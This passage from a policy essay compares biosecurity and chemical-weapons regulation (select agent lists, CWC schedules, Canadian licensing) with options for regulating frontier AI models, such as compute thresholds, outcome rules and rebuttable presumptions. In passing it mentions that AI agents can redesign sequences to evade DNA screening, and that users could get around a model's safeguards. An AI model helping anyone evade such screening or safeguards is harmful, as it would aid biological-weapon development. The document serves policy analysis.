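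A joint statement by Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI on December 5 shows a different danger. Each company said that, while testing unreleased models, it had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher, neither of which affected any system in use. The December findings concern systems in use, though the companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public.

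In this case, the danger lies in the knowledge. Someone who stole the researchers' notes would not need the model, just as someone could misuse a published recipe for a virus without visiting the laboratory. The companies have chosen to restrict access to the findings and withhold their methods. A rule that applied only when a company released a model would not have covered either.

### Rare harms and divided experts

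Experts disagree about the worst harms from AI, and the experimental evidence is mixed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews experiments on whether language models help people work toward biological weapons. Two early experiments, by OpenAI and the research organization RAND, found no significant advantage over using the internet alone. In a later trial with 153 participants, access to models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' success at laboratory tasks. But in a 2026 study of computer-based tasks, novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

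These results can all be right, since planning an experiment is different from carrying it out. They still leave much room for disagreement about the chance of a catastrophe. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) shows that even a much simpler quantity, the length of task a model can complete, shifts by a factor of 2.3 if the estimates of how long people take are systematically off.

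One objection is that the disagreement about risk is milder in biology than in AI. Pandemics have happened, so people who argue about a laboratory leak at least know what they are arguing about, whereas nobody has seen an AI system escape control and kill large numbers of people. The objection seems right about that kind of danger, and the comparison with pathogens helps least there. For biological misuse, the comparison is hardly an analogy, because the history of pandemics is as relevant to one started with a model's help as to any other.

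The second premise also weakens the fourth, because uncertainty is a reason to distrust both lists and the forecasts that would replace them. Anderson-Samways and Acharya point out that if experts disagree enough about an ability, a regulator cannot match its rules to a level of risk. In that case, they would consider slowing or pausing development until the evidence improves.

### The pace of change

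The law requires officials to review the select agent list every two years. To see what could happen in AI between two such reviews, take the "time horizon" that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses to measure progress. This is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that it is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. Over 24 months that gives

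2^(24 ÷ 3.6) = 2^6.67 ≈ 102

or roughly a hundredfold increase. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, so the same trend would take them to about 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work, by the next review.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. ErnestScribbler reanalyzed METR's trend and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation tried. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor cancels out when one horizon is divided by another, so it makes no difference here. METR (2026) had published slower estimates in January.

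| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | METR, November 2026 | about 100-fold |
| 3.2 to 4.0 months | The same, 10% shorter or longer | about 170-fold to 67-fold |
| 131 days | METR, January 2026, models since 2023 | about 48-fold |
| 197 days | METR, January 2026, full record | about 13-fold |

Even 13-fold growth is a lot for a list to miss, and the trend could steepen. METR examined how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Its main finding, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that capabilities are advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The latest review of the select agent list took 58 months from the first request for comments to the final changes. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about 70,000-fold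 in that time, but it would be rash to plan on that much growth because the trend could also stall.

Forecasters find the measure hard to interpret even over a few months. Cotra (2026) guessed in January that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, METR estimated 12 hours for a new model, with a range of 5 to 66, and Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the January guess was much too low. The November figure of 27 hours is close to that guess, though it comes from a new and harder set of tasks and so is not strictly comparable.

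Danger also does not rise in proportion to a model's horizon. A model that can do a hundred times as much software work unaided is not a hundred times as likely to cause a catastrophe, and current models may already be capable enough to pose some dangers.

With those cautions, the pace argument is stronger for AI than for pathogens. Plague is as dangerous as it was when officials first listed it, and the last review kept most entries. The select agent list fails mainly because of what it leaves out. A list of AI models would have the same fault, and the models on it would also soon have few users.

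Fixed thresholds also become outdated. Suppose a legislature had decided in January 2026 to regulate any model with a time horizon of at least 24 hours. The rule would have seemed to cover only the most advanced models. If the trend held, ordinary models would soon pass the threshold, and the regulator would be supervising most of the industry. A fixed compute threshold, by contrast, covers too little as algorithms improve.

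A threshold that describes the harm lasts longer than one that names models or sets a fixed number. "Able to give an amateur real help with a biological weapon" will mean much the same in 2030 as it does today, however many models meet it, although the test for it will go out of date. The harm can also shrink, since a model that breaks an old form of encryption matters much less once everyone stops using it. The pace of AI is therefore a strong objection to naming models, nearly as strong an objection to fixed numbers, and only a weak one to describing outcomes.

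The speed of AI progress counts against slow procedures of every kind. At METR's rate, the leading models' time horizon would grow about 1.8-fold during a 90-day review like the one in the 2026 pathogen policy. The model under review would stay the same while competing models improved.

### A hazard that changes after the assessment

A vial of anthrax stays about as dangerous from one day to the next, but an AI model's danger depends on what people do with it, such as training it further, connecting it to tools or letting it compute for longer on each question. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect people out of its training data. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which researchers then trained the model further on 110 such viruses, which gave it a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. A regulator's assessment of the original model would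 not have applied to the altered one.

The danger a pathogen poses can change, as an AI model's can. Scientists modify pathogens, which is why gain-of-function rules exist, and the harm a pathogen can do depends on who is immune and which drugs work. But modifying a virus takes a laboratory and skill, while modifying a model whose weights are public may take only modest computing power. It is therefore sensible to assess a model together with the changes people could foreseeably make to it. Risk factors allow for this more easily than a list of named systems does, though they make the assessment harder.

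If the developer keeps the weights private, a frontier model can be easier to regulate than a pathogen. The developer controls which tools the model has and who may train it, and can withdraw it everywhere at once, which nobody can do with an escaped virus.

A registration system like the select agent program's would not work for software that anyone can download and copy. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Researchers assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail, and 61.5 percent of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source.

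Possession of the largest private models may be easier to control than possession of pathogens, until someone steals or publishes the weights. Only a handful of companies hold these weights, compared with 230 institutions registered for select agents in 2024. An intruder also cannot rebuild a model from a small part of its weights, as they could grow a pathogen from a trace left on a glove.

AI's many ordinary uses make a mistaken suspension more harmful. If officials wrongly suspend a tuberculosis study, one laboratory stops work and a treatment may arrive later, but suspending a general-purpose model also takes it away from everyone who uses it for accounting or homework. Weighing benefits against risks is also harder, because nobody can list the benefits. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, note that a model built for no particular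 purpose fits badly into a framework that assesses projects by their purpose.

This is a good argument against copying the American ban on funding. It is weaker against milder rules, because a developer can restrict one dangerous ability and leave the rest alone. Several companies have trained models to refuse risky biology questions, and SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that some newer models score lower than their predecessors on biology tests as a result. A rule could require this kind of restriction and still let models help with homework.

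### Grants and staff

The US pathogen policy works mainly by threatening to withhold federal research money. Grinbaum and Adomaitis, who want to apply similar rules to AI, concede that this threat means little to privately funded companies. This weakens the analogy in how the rules are enforced, but not in what triggers them. The select agent rules and Canada's statute apply even to people who have never received a grant, so a legislature can impose duties based on risk factors without funding the people it regulates.

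Governments also have other means of pressure. SecureBio recounts that when Anthropic released Fable, a model for the general public, officials feared that users could get around its safeguards. The Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it worldwide. The department has since lifted the restrictions. Officials had the power to act but lacked a settled procedure for deciding when to use it, which a trigger in law is supposed to provide.

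Anderson-Samways and Acharya suggest that the US government can hire life scientists more easily than AI experts because it funds much of the life sciences, runs some of the field's main institutions and pays salaries closer to what life scientists would earn elsewhere. None of this is true of frontier AI. Britain's AISI shows that a government can still build a capable team, though AISI is only one institute and does not have to license the models it tests.

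A regulator could rely on outside experts instead, but they depend on the companies for access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on unusually deep access to a leading developer. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Pathogen inspectors have a legal right to see a lab's freezers. Outside evaluators of AI would need a similar right, and a regulator would need to see even the evidence withheld from the public.

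### Whether controls on software can hold

Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the Carnegie proposal to regulate developers by their spending, made a more basic objection in the newsletter Hyperdimensional in early 2024. He argued that software is a form of knowledge and spreads like one, and that the cost of any given ability keeps falling. The French company Mistral had just matched OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with a model about a quarter of its size, and someone had spent about $1,000 on rented computing to train a model that designs genetic sequences. "Today's frontier is tomorrow's old news", Ball wrote, so rules for leading companies would soon miss the models that mattered, and a terrorist would ignore them anyway. He thought enforcing the rules against everyone would take something like China's internet controls.

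Ball would instead regulate the physical steps of making a pathogen. These take DNA and a laboratory, so governments could control exports of DNA synthesis machines, require companies to screen DNA orders, and make data centers and automated laboratories check who their customers are.

Much of this has held up. Models with public weights now match the best closed models on small hacking tasks within four or five months. If the purpose of regulation were to prevent anyone from ever gaining an ability, Ball would be right that it cannot work.

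But even a delay can be useful, because it gives defenders time to prepare. Before releasing Mythos widely, Anthropic gave early access to selected companies and government agencies, which SecureBio credits with giving defenders time to find and strengthen exposed systems. Anthropic and OpenAI likewise say that finding weaknesses in cryptography early "gives defenders time to act", and both have moved their own switch to safer standards forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. A rule meant to create such a delay has to bind only the few developers who reach a dangerous ability first. It doesn't have to bind terrorists or control the whole internet.

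The delay may still be too short. The end of June is almost seven months after the December 5 announcement, which is longer than the recent gap in hacking ability between closed and open models. The comparison is rough, because these findings came from unreleased models that others may take longer to match, and the companies say their critical systems will switch earlier. Many other organizations will be slower. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

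Ball's alternative also has a gap, because a cyberattack has no physical step, like ordering DNA, at which it could be stopped. In biology, AI is weakening the checkpoint Ball wants to rely on, since it can redesign a dangerous sequence so that screening misses it. Chan and colleagues report that on one set of tests, which included evading such screening, every AI agent outperformed the median human expert.

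For hacking, early control of leading models is about the only thing that can give defenders time. For biological weapons, physical controls probably matter more, because a few months is not long enough to prepare for an unknown virus. Rules for AI models help there mostly by keeping the physical controls effective for longer.

### Borrowing the categories themselves

Some writers have adapted specific biosecurity rules for AI. Grinbaum and Adomaitis rewrote, for language models, the seven categories of worrying experiment that a US advisory board set out in 2007. Those categories closely resemble the seven outcomes in the 2026 policy.

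| Category in biology | Version for language models |
|---|---|
| Makes an agent more harmful | Makes disinformation, deepfakes or cyberattacks more effective |
| Disrupts immunity or a vaccine | Outpaces countermeasures such as watermarks and fact-checking |
| Resists treatment or evades detection | Behaves in unpredictable or undetectable ways |
| Spreads more easily | Disguises malicious code or text, and produces harmful text faster than people can control |
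| Infects new hosts | Makes attacks cheap enough for more people to carry out |
| Makes a population more susceptible | Makes society more dependent on AI-generated content |
| Creates a new agent or revives an extinct one | Produces new kinds of harm |

The translation is ingenious but would make a poor trigger, because almost any capable language model fits most of the right-hand column. In biology, the categories cover only a small number of experiments in a very large field. Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that research on capable language models in general can count as dual-use research of concern. Some of the matches are also loose, such as "new hosts", which refers to new victims in the original but new attackers in the translation.

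Grinbaum and Adomaitis also explain why the biological version made little lasting difference to science. Researchers were asked to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible", and few biologists could apply this or similar phrases at the bench. Grinbaum and Adomaitis still defend the idea for its symbolic and political value, as a sign that society takes AI seriously. It may have that value, but a legal trigger also has to separate the projects it covers from those it doesn't. A condition about the size of the harm, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would narrow what the table covers more than better wording in its rows would.

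Anderson-Samways and Acharya adapted the yellow flag that the 2010 committee described for DNA sequences. If a model proved dangerous, evaluators would look back for early signs in its behavior, or for unusual features of its size, data or training, and record them in a database. A later model with the same features would warrant more caution. This approach is modest and fairly easy to start, but it relies on dangers that have already appeared.

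Biosafety levels have been adapted to AI more successfully. In 2023 Anthropic adopted AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on them, in which more dangerous abilities require stronger protection of the model's weights and tighter limits on use. In May 2025 it applied the third level to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before establishing that the model needed it. The laboratory handbook likewise advises stricter safeguards when there is too little information to judge a risk.

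The levels work in biology partly because laboratory workers who ignore them may be the first to catch the disease, so laboratories had reason to follow the handbook even where it was only advice. An AI developer's staff face no such danger from their own model, and a careless decision would mostly harm other people. Levels for AI would therefore depend more on legal force than the biological ones did.

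## Using lists and risk factors together

Most of the rules described so far combine lists and risk factors to some degree. Officials used risk factors to write the select agent list, and the 2026 pathogen policy names mirror organisms in a footnote. People drafting AI law would benefit from working out how to combine the two so that one covers the other's gaps. Chemical weapons law has the longest record of deliberately combining them this way.

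### A general ban with lists for inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, uses a general definition of what it bans. The treaty text, published by the body that implements it, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Such a chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or farming, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The treaty therefore lets a waterworks own tonnes of chlorine for treating water but prohibits an army from owning any to fill shells.

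The treaty also has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors may check. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that these lists "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Officials choose the entries by risk factors, including whether anyone has used a chemical as a weapon, how toxic it is, and whether it closely resembles a listed chemical and probably behaves like it.

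Soviet scientists developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War, and Western governments knew about them by the 1990s. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, explain that these governments kept the agents out of the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations because naming them could have exposed intelligence sources and drawn attention to a new class of weapon. In March 2018 somebody used a Novichok against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent, in Salisbury, England. That June two residents of nearby Amesbury found a discarded perfume bottle containing a Novichok, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. The treaty's schedules did not name the agent, but its general clause already banned using it as a weapon.

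The treaty's members took almost 21 months to agree on listing the Novichoks, and the change took effect in June 2020. They argued mainly about how wide the entries should be. The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) adopted a proposal from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands for two families of molecules. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, reports an estimate that these families contain about 300 billion possible molecules, not counting ring-shaped variants. Russia's versions of the same two entries covered seven molecules. Russia objected that the wide version might include substances of fairly low toxicity, which is probably true. But a chemist could avoid the narrow version's restrictions by slightly enlarging a molecule.

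Listing these agents added supervision to an existing ban. Governments now have to declare facilities that make them and admit inspectors, though laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year of the most strictly controlled chemicals for research or medicine are exempt. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that governments did not have to declare Novichok facilities they had already dismantled.

About ten weeks after the new entries took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. OPCW (2020) found that the nerve agent resembled chemicals in two of the new entries but was not on any schedule. Navalny survived but later died in a Russian prison. The UK, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands said in a joint statement that samples from Navalny contained epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs, and that poisoning was very likely the cause of death (Government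 of Sweden, 2026). Russia says that he died naturally. The five governments reported a breach of the treaty (German Federal Foreign Office, 2026). The ban applies to toxic chemicals whatever their origin, so the governments' case did not depend on epibatidine being on a list.

The general clause has not made violations easy to prove. In 2021 Britain and 44 other countries used a formal treaty procedure to question Russia about the 2020 poisoning. Russia replied with many documents that, according to Kelle, did not address their concerns. Kelle adds that even a list can be hard to use, because a chemist can usually tell whether a molecule fits a schedule but many of the people who oversee compliance are not chemists. Governments had negotiated the treaty mainly to restrain war between states, so the poisonings also raised a question about its scope. Kelle recommended that members reaffirm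 the general clause and make clear that it covers more than war between states.

An AI law could copy this structure. It might prohibit anyone from releasing, without adequate safeguards, a model that can materially help someone make a biological weapon. It might separately list the models whose developers must report to the regulator and give testers access. Developers of unlisted models would not face routine testing, but the prohibition would still apply to them.

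The purpose test would not work as well for AI. A government with a warehouse of nerve agent would struggle to name a peaceful use for it, but the developer of a general-purpose model can name thousands. The general clause in an AI law would therefore have to depend on what the model can do, which is difficult to test.

### A short list inside a wide license

Canada requires a license for work with most human pathogens, including modified ones that nobody has named, and adds stricter duties for a short list. It also bans all work with the pathogens on one schedule, which contained only smallpox virus when Anderson-Samways and Acharya wrote.

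This arrangement makes an omission from the short list less serious. A privately funded American laboratory can work with a dangerous pathogen without registering if officials forget to list it. In Canada, a laboratory working with a pathogen left off the short list still needs a license and an oversight plan, and its staff must tell the biosafety officer about work that could make the pathogen more virulent or contagious.

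For AI, the wide layer could be a simple registration of developers, perhaps those that spend above a certain amount, and the short list could name models that need strong protection against theft. Anderson-Samways and Acharya would keep the wide layer narrower than Canada's. They want licenses only for developing the highest-risk models, because wider licensing could stifle innovation and entrench the leading companies. Registration without a license would avoid much of that harm but would give officials less power to stop a developer.

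### Presumptions that a developer can rebut

A rebuttable presumption is a legal conclusion that follows from an easily established fact and stands until someone disproves it. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained using more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities and so poses systemic risk.

The European Commission's *Article 52* allows a developer to contest the classification in the notification it sends the Commission about the model. The developer has to show that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the Commission must reject arguments that lack enough support, and the classification then stands.

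The presumption lets the Commission use compute as a trigger without proving that compute makes a model dangerous. It can also take effect early, because developers plan training and allocate computing power in advance, according to the Act's preamble (reproduced in *Recital 112* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). And it puts the burden of argument on the developer, who already has the test results and knows what went into the training data.

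Some rebuttals will be much easier than others. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP so inefficiently that its model performs like leading models from several years earlier. Ordinary benchmark scores would be strong evidence that its capabilities are not high-impact. A company with a leading model would have to show that the model cannot do certain dangerous things, and no practical number of tests can rule out a very small risk. The procedure will mostly exempt weak models, which seems the right result.

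No such presumption applies below the threshold. The Commission can designate a smaller model, but someone must first notice it and gather the evidence. A legislature could narrow this gap by adding presumptions based on other easily established facts. For example, it could presume that a model trained mainly on the answers of a covered model is covered too.

### Commitments that depend on a capability

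A conditional commitment sets out in advance which safeguards must follow if a certain capability appears. Nobody has to predict when the capability will appear, and the people responsible decide on their response before they are under pressure to release anything.

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) proposed an "if-then" strategy of this kind for AI in biology. It recommended that the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute monitor the data available for training as well as the abilities of finished models. New data can be an early sign of a new ability, because large datasets have to exist before anyone can train on them. AlphaFold, for example, learned from about 200,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories.

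In March 2025, the National Academies suggested that if researchers establish clear links between viral sequences and virulence, the agencies should test whether AI models can predict or design virulence. They also suggested that if a model can predictably generate a new virus that can replicate, the agencies should assess the risk of bioweapons. At the time, no available AI tool could design a virus from scratch, though some could redesign toxins.

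Later that year, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford used AI to design bacterial viruses. Whether these met the second condition is debatable. The scientists started from a known virus, so the results may not count as "new", and only some of the designs worked, so the success may not count as "predictably". A conditional commitment needs wording as precise as any other trigger, or people will argue about the condition when they should be acting on it.

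The responses in the published examples are also mild, consisting of evaluating, watching and assessing. Under the proposal, crossing a threshold should activate mitigation, but the examples do not specify any. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels go further because they specify the safeguards. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity*, a December 2025 commentary, praises the proposal for not restricting research based on speculation. This is a fair point about vaccine research, but a commitment that takes effect only once the dangerous ability exists may come too late to be useful.

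Suppose a safeguard takes six months to build, and the relevant ability doubles every 3.6 months, which is METR's estimate for the length of software tasks that models can complete. While engineers build the safeguard, the ability grows by a factor of

2^(6 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 3.2

so work on the safeguard has to begin when models are at less than a third of the dangerous level. A condition based on data could give more notice, provided that the agencies know the data exists. A company that builds a private dataset has no reason to tell them unless the law requires it.

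### The IAPS recommendation

Anderson-Samways and Acharya recommend choosing the tool according to how well people understand the danger. They would use a checklist to require standard measures where a hazard is clearly severe and people know how to control it, as with plague bacteria. Checklists also let auditors quickly set aside systems known to be low-risk, such as small, narrow models in low-stakes uses, and help even experts remember every step of a complicated task, such as surgery. Anderson-Samways and Acharya suggest that checklists for AI include tests such as the Machiavelli benchmark, which scores how harmfully a model responds to a standard set of situations.

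Where a danger is extreme, uncertain or changing quickly, they would have regulators use judgment to assess each case. They propose slowing or pausing development where experts disagree too widely for such assessment to work, until there is enough evidence that the risk is acceptable. They would also invest more in safety research, but warn that some of it could speed up the development of dangerous capabilities.

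They also recommend layered defenses: several independent safeguards, so that no single failure is disastrous. Some of these can lie outside the AI company, such as better protection against hacking at important institutions. How much the layers help depends on whether they are independent. If three safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time, independently, all three fail 0.1 percent of the time (0.1³). But if there is also a 1 percent chance that something defeats all of them at once, such as a dishonest employee with access to everything, the chance that all three fail rises to about 1.1 percent.

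The recommendation sensibly matches each tool to the dangers it suits, but it doesn't specify who decides that an assessment is too unreliable to use, or what evidence would end a pause. A developer will nearly always think the assessment is good enough, while a cautious official may never think so. A legislature could settle part of this beforehand by setting conditions in law, for example that a pause ends once two independent teams, using different methods, both estimate the risk to be below a stated level.

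### Four models under four rules

The differences between these designs are easier to see with invented models. Suppose the following four are all dangerous, though nobody knows this at first.

- A large general model, trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, can guide an amateur through much of the work of making a biological weapon.
- A small biology model, trained with 6 × 10²³ FLOP on genetic sequences, can help an expert make a virus more transmissible.
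- A distilled model, trained with 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP on the large model's answers, keeps most of its knowledge of weapons.
- The large model, once a customer gives it hacking tools and far more computing power for each task, can break into well-defended networks, which it could not do before.

The named list contains only the large model, which officials added after testing it. The compute threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP. The outcome rule covers any model that can materially help someone make a biological weapon or can break into well-defended networks without human help.

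The combined rule has five parts:

1. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP is dangerous, unless the developer shows otherwise.
2. It presumes the same of a model trained mainly on a covered model's answers.
3. Developers must report any model trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²³ FLOP, the figure in President Biden's rescinded order.
4. Developers must reassess a covered model when they or their customers substantially increase its tools or computing power.
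5. The regulator may designate any other model that meets the outcome rule, and must then publish its name and the reasons.

Each cell gives the verdict and what the regulator has to know to reach it.

| Model | Named list | Compute threshold | Outcome rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large general model | Covered. Its name, after earlier tests | Covered. Its training compute | Covered. Test results with its refusals switched off | Covered. Its training compute, plus test results if the developer objects |
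| Small biology model | Missed. Somebody would first have to discover the danger | Missed. More compute data would not help | Covered. Evidence that its designs work | Reported. Its training data and compute; full coverage needs evidence that its designs work |
| Distilled model | Missed. It has a new name | Missed. More compute data would not help | Covered. That it exists, and its test results | Covered. That it exists, and whose answers trained it |
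| Large model with tools and more computing | Covered, but nobody looks for the new danger | Covered, but its training compute has not changed | Covered. New tests with the same tools and computing power | Covered and reassessed. That its tools or computing power have changed |

The list and the threshold miss the same two models. The threshold would still be more useful, because it would have covered the large model during training, whereas officials could not list that model until they had tested the finished version.

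In principle the outcome rule covers everything, but it depends on evidence that is slow and sometimes dangerous to produce. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* notes that somebody has to make and test an AI-generated biological design to find out whether it works. To prove that the small biology model can make a virus more transmissible, a scientist would have to make the virus, which is the kind of research the 2026 policy bars from federal funding. A regulator would have to rely on safer substitutes, such as designs for harmless viruses, and accept less certainty.

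The combined rule relies on facts that are easier to establish, but it can still miss models. A developer that secretly distilled the large model might never report having done so. The large model's developer might notice a customer collecting a trillion tokens of answers, unless the customer spread the requests over many accounts. A developer would not have to report a biology model trained with 9 × 10²² FLOP, however dangerous it was, so the regulator would have to find and designate it.

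All four models in the table are dangerous, so it does not show false alarms. Under the combined rule, the developer of a harmless crop model would also have to report it if its training passed 10²³ FLOP. The developer would lose perhaps a few hours if the report was a short form, and far more if it automatically led to an audit.

### Objections to combining them

Each added part brings its own paperwork, and complying with even one can be burdensome. Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite surveys from 2004 and 2005 in which about 40 percent of select agent researchers said they had spent research funds on required security upgrades, and more than 20 percent said the rules affected their ability to collaborate. An official at a high-containment laboratory told them that one researcher there faced a year's wait to register. If an AI developer had to satisfy a list, a threshold and an outcome rule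 separately, it could end up describing the same tests to three offices. A single filing that counted for all three would remove much of this burden, but the developer would still have to pay for the tests.

The parts of a combined system can also conflict. Under current American rules, the select agent program could approve a restricted experiment that the 2026 policy bars from federal funding. The chemical weapons schedules avoid one such conflict by stating which entry prevails. Some of the Novichoks that members added to Schedule 1 already fell within a broad entry in Schedule 2, and Kelle notes that the Schedule 2 entry does not apply to any chemical that Schedule 1 also covers. An AI law would need a similar rule. It would also have to state whether a developer that completed every item on a checklist has a defense if its model causes harm anyway, since such a defense would in effect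 let the checklist override the general clause.

The most serious objection is that officials can gain power without anyone noticing. People plan around the list or the number because those are easy to read, and pay little attention to the general clause until an official uses it. The European Commission can designate models below the EU's compute threshold on its own initiative, and can update the criteria for doing so without new legislation. It may have good reasons to use both powers, but a company that had checked only its training compute would be surprised to have its model designated.

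A general clause can also fall out of use if everyone gets used to consulting the list. If the regulator published every designation with its reasons, outsiders could see whether it was using the clause too freely or not at all. A legislature could also make each designation lapse after a year unless the regulator renewed it with fresh evidence, though the regulator would then spend time renewing the obvious cases.
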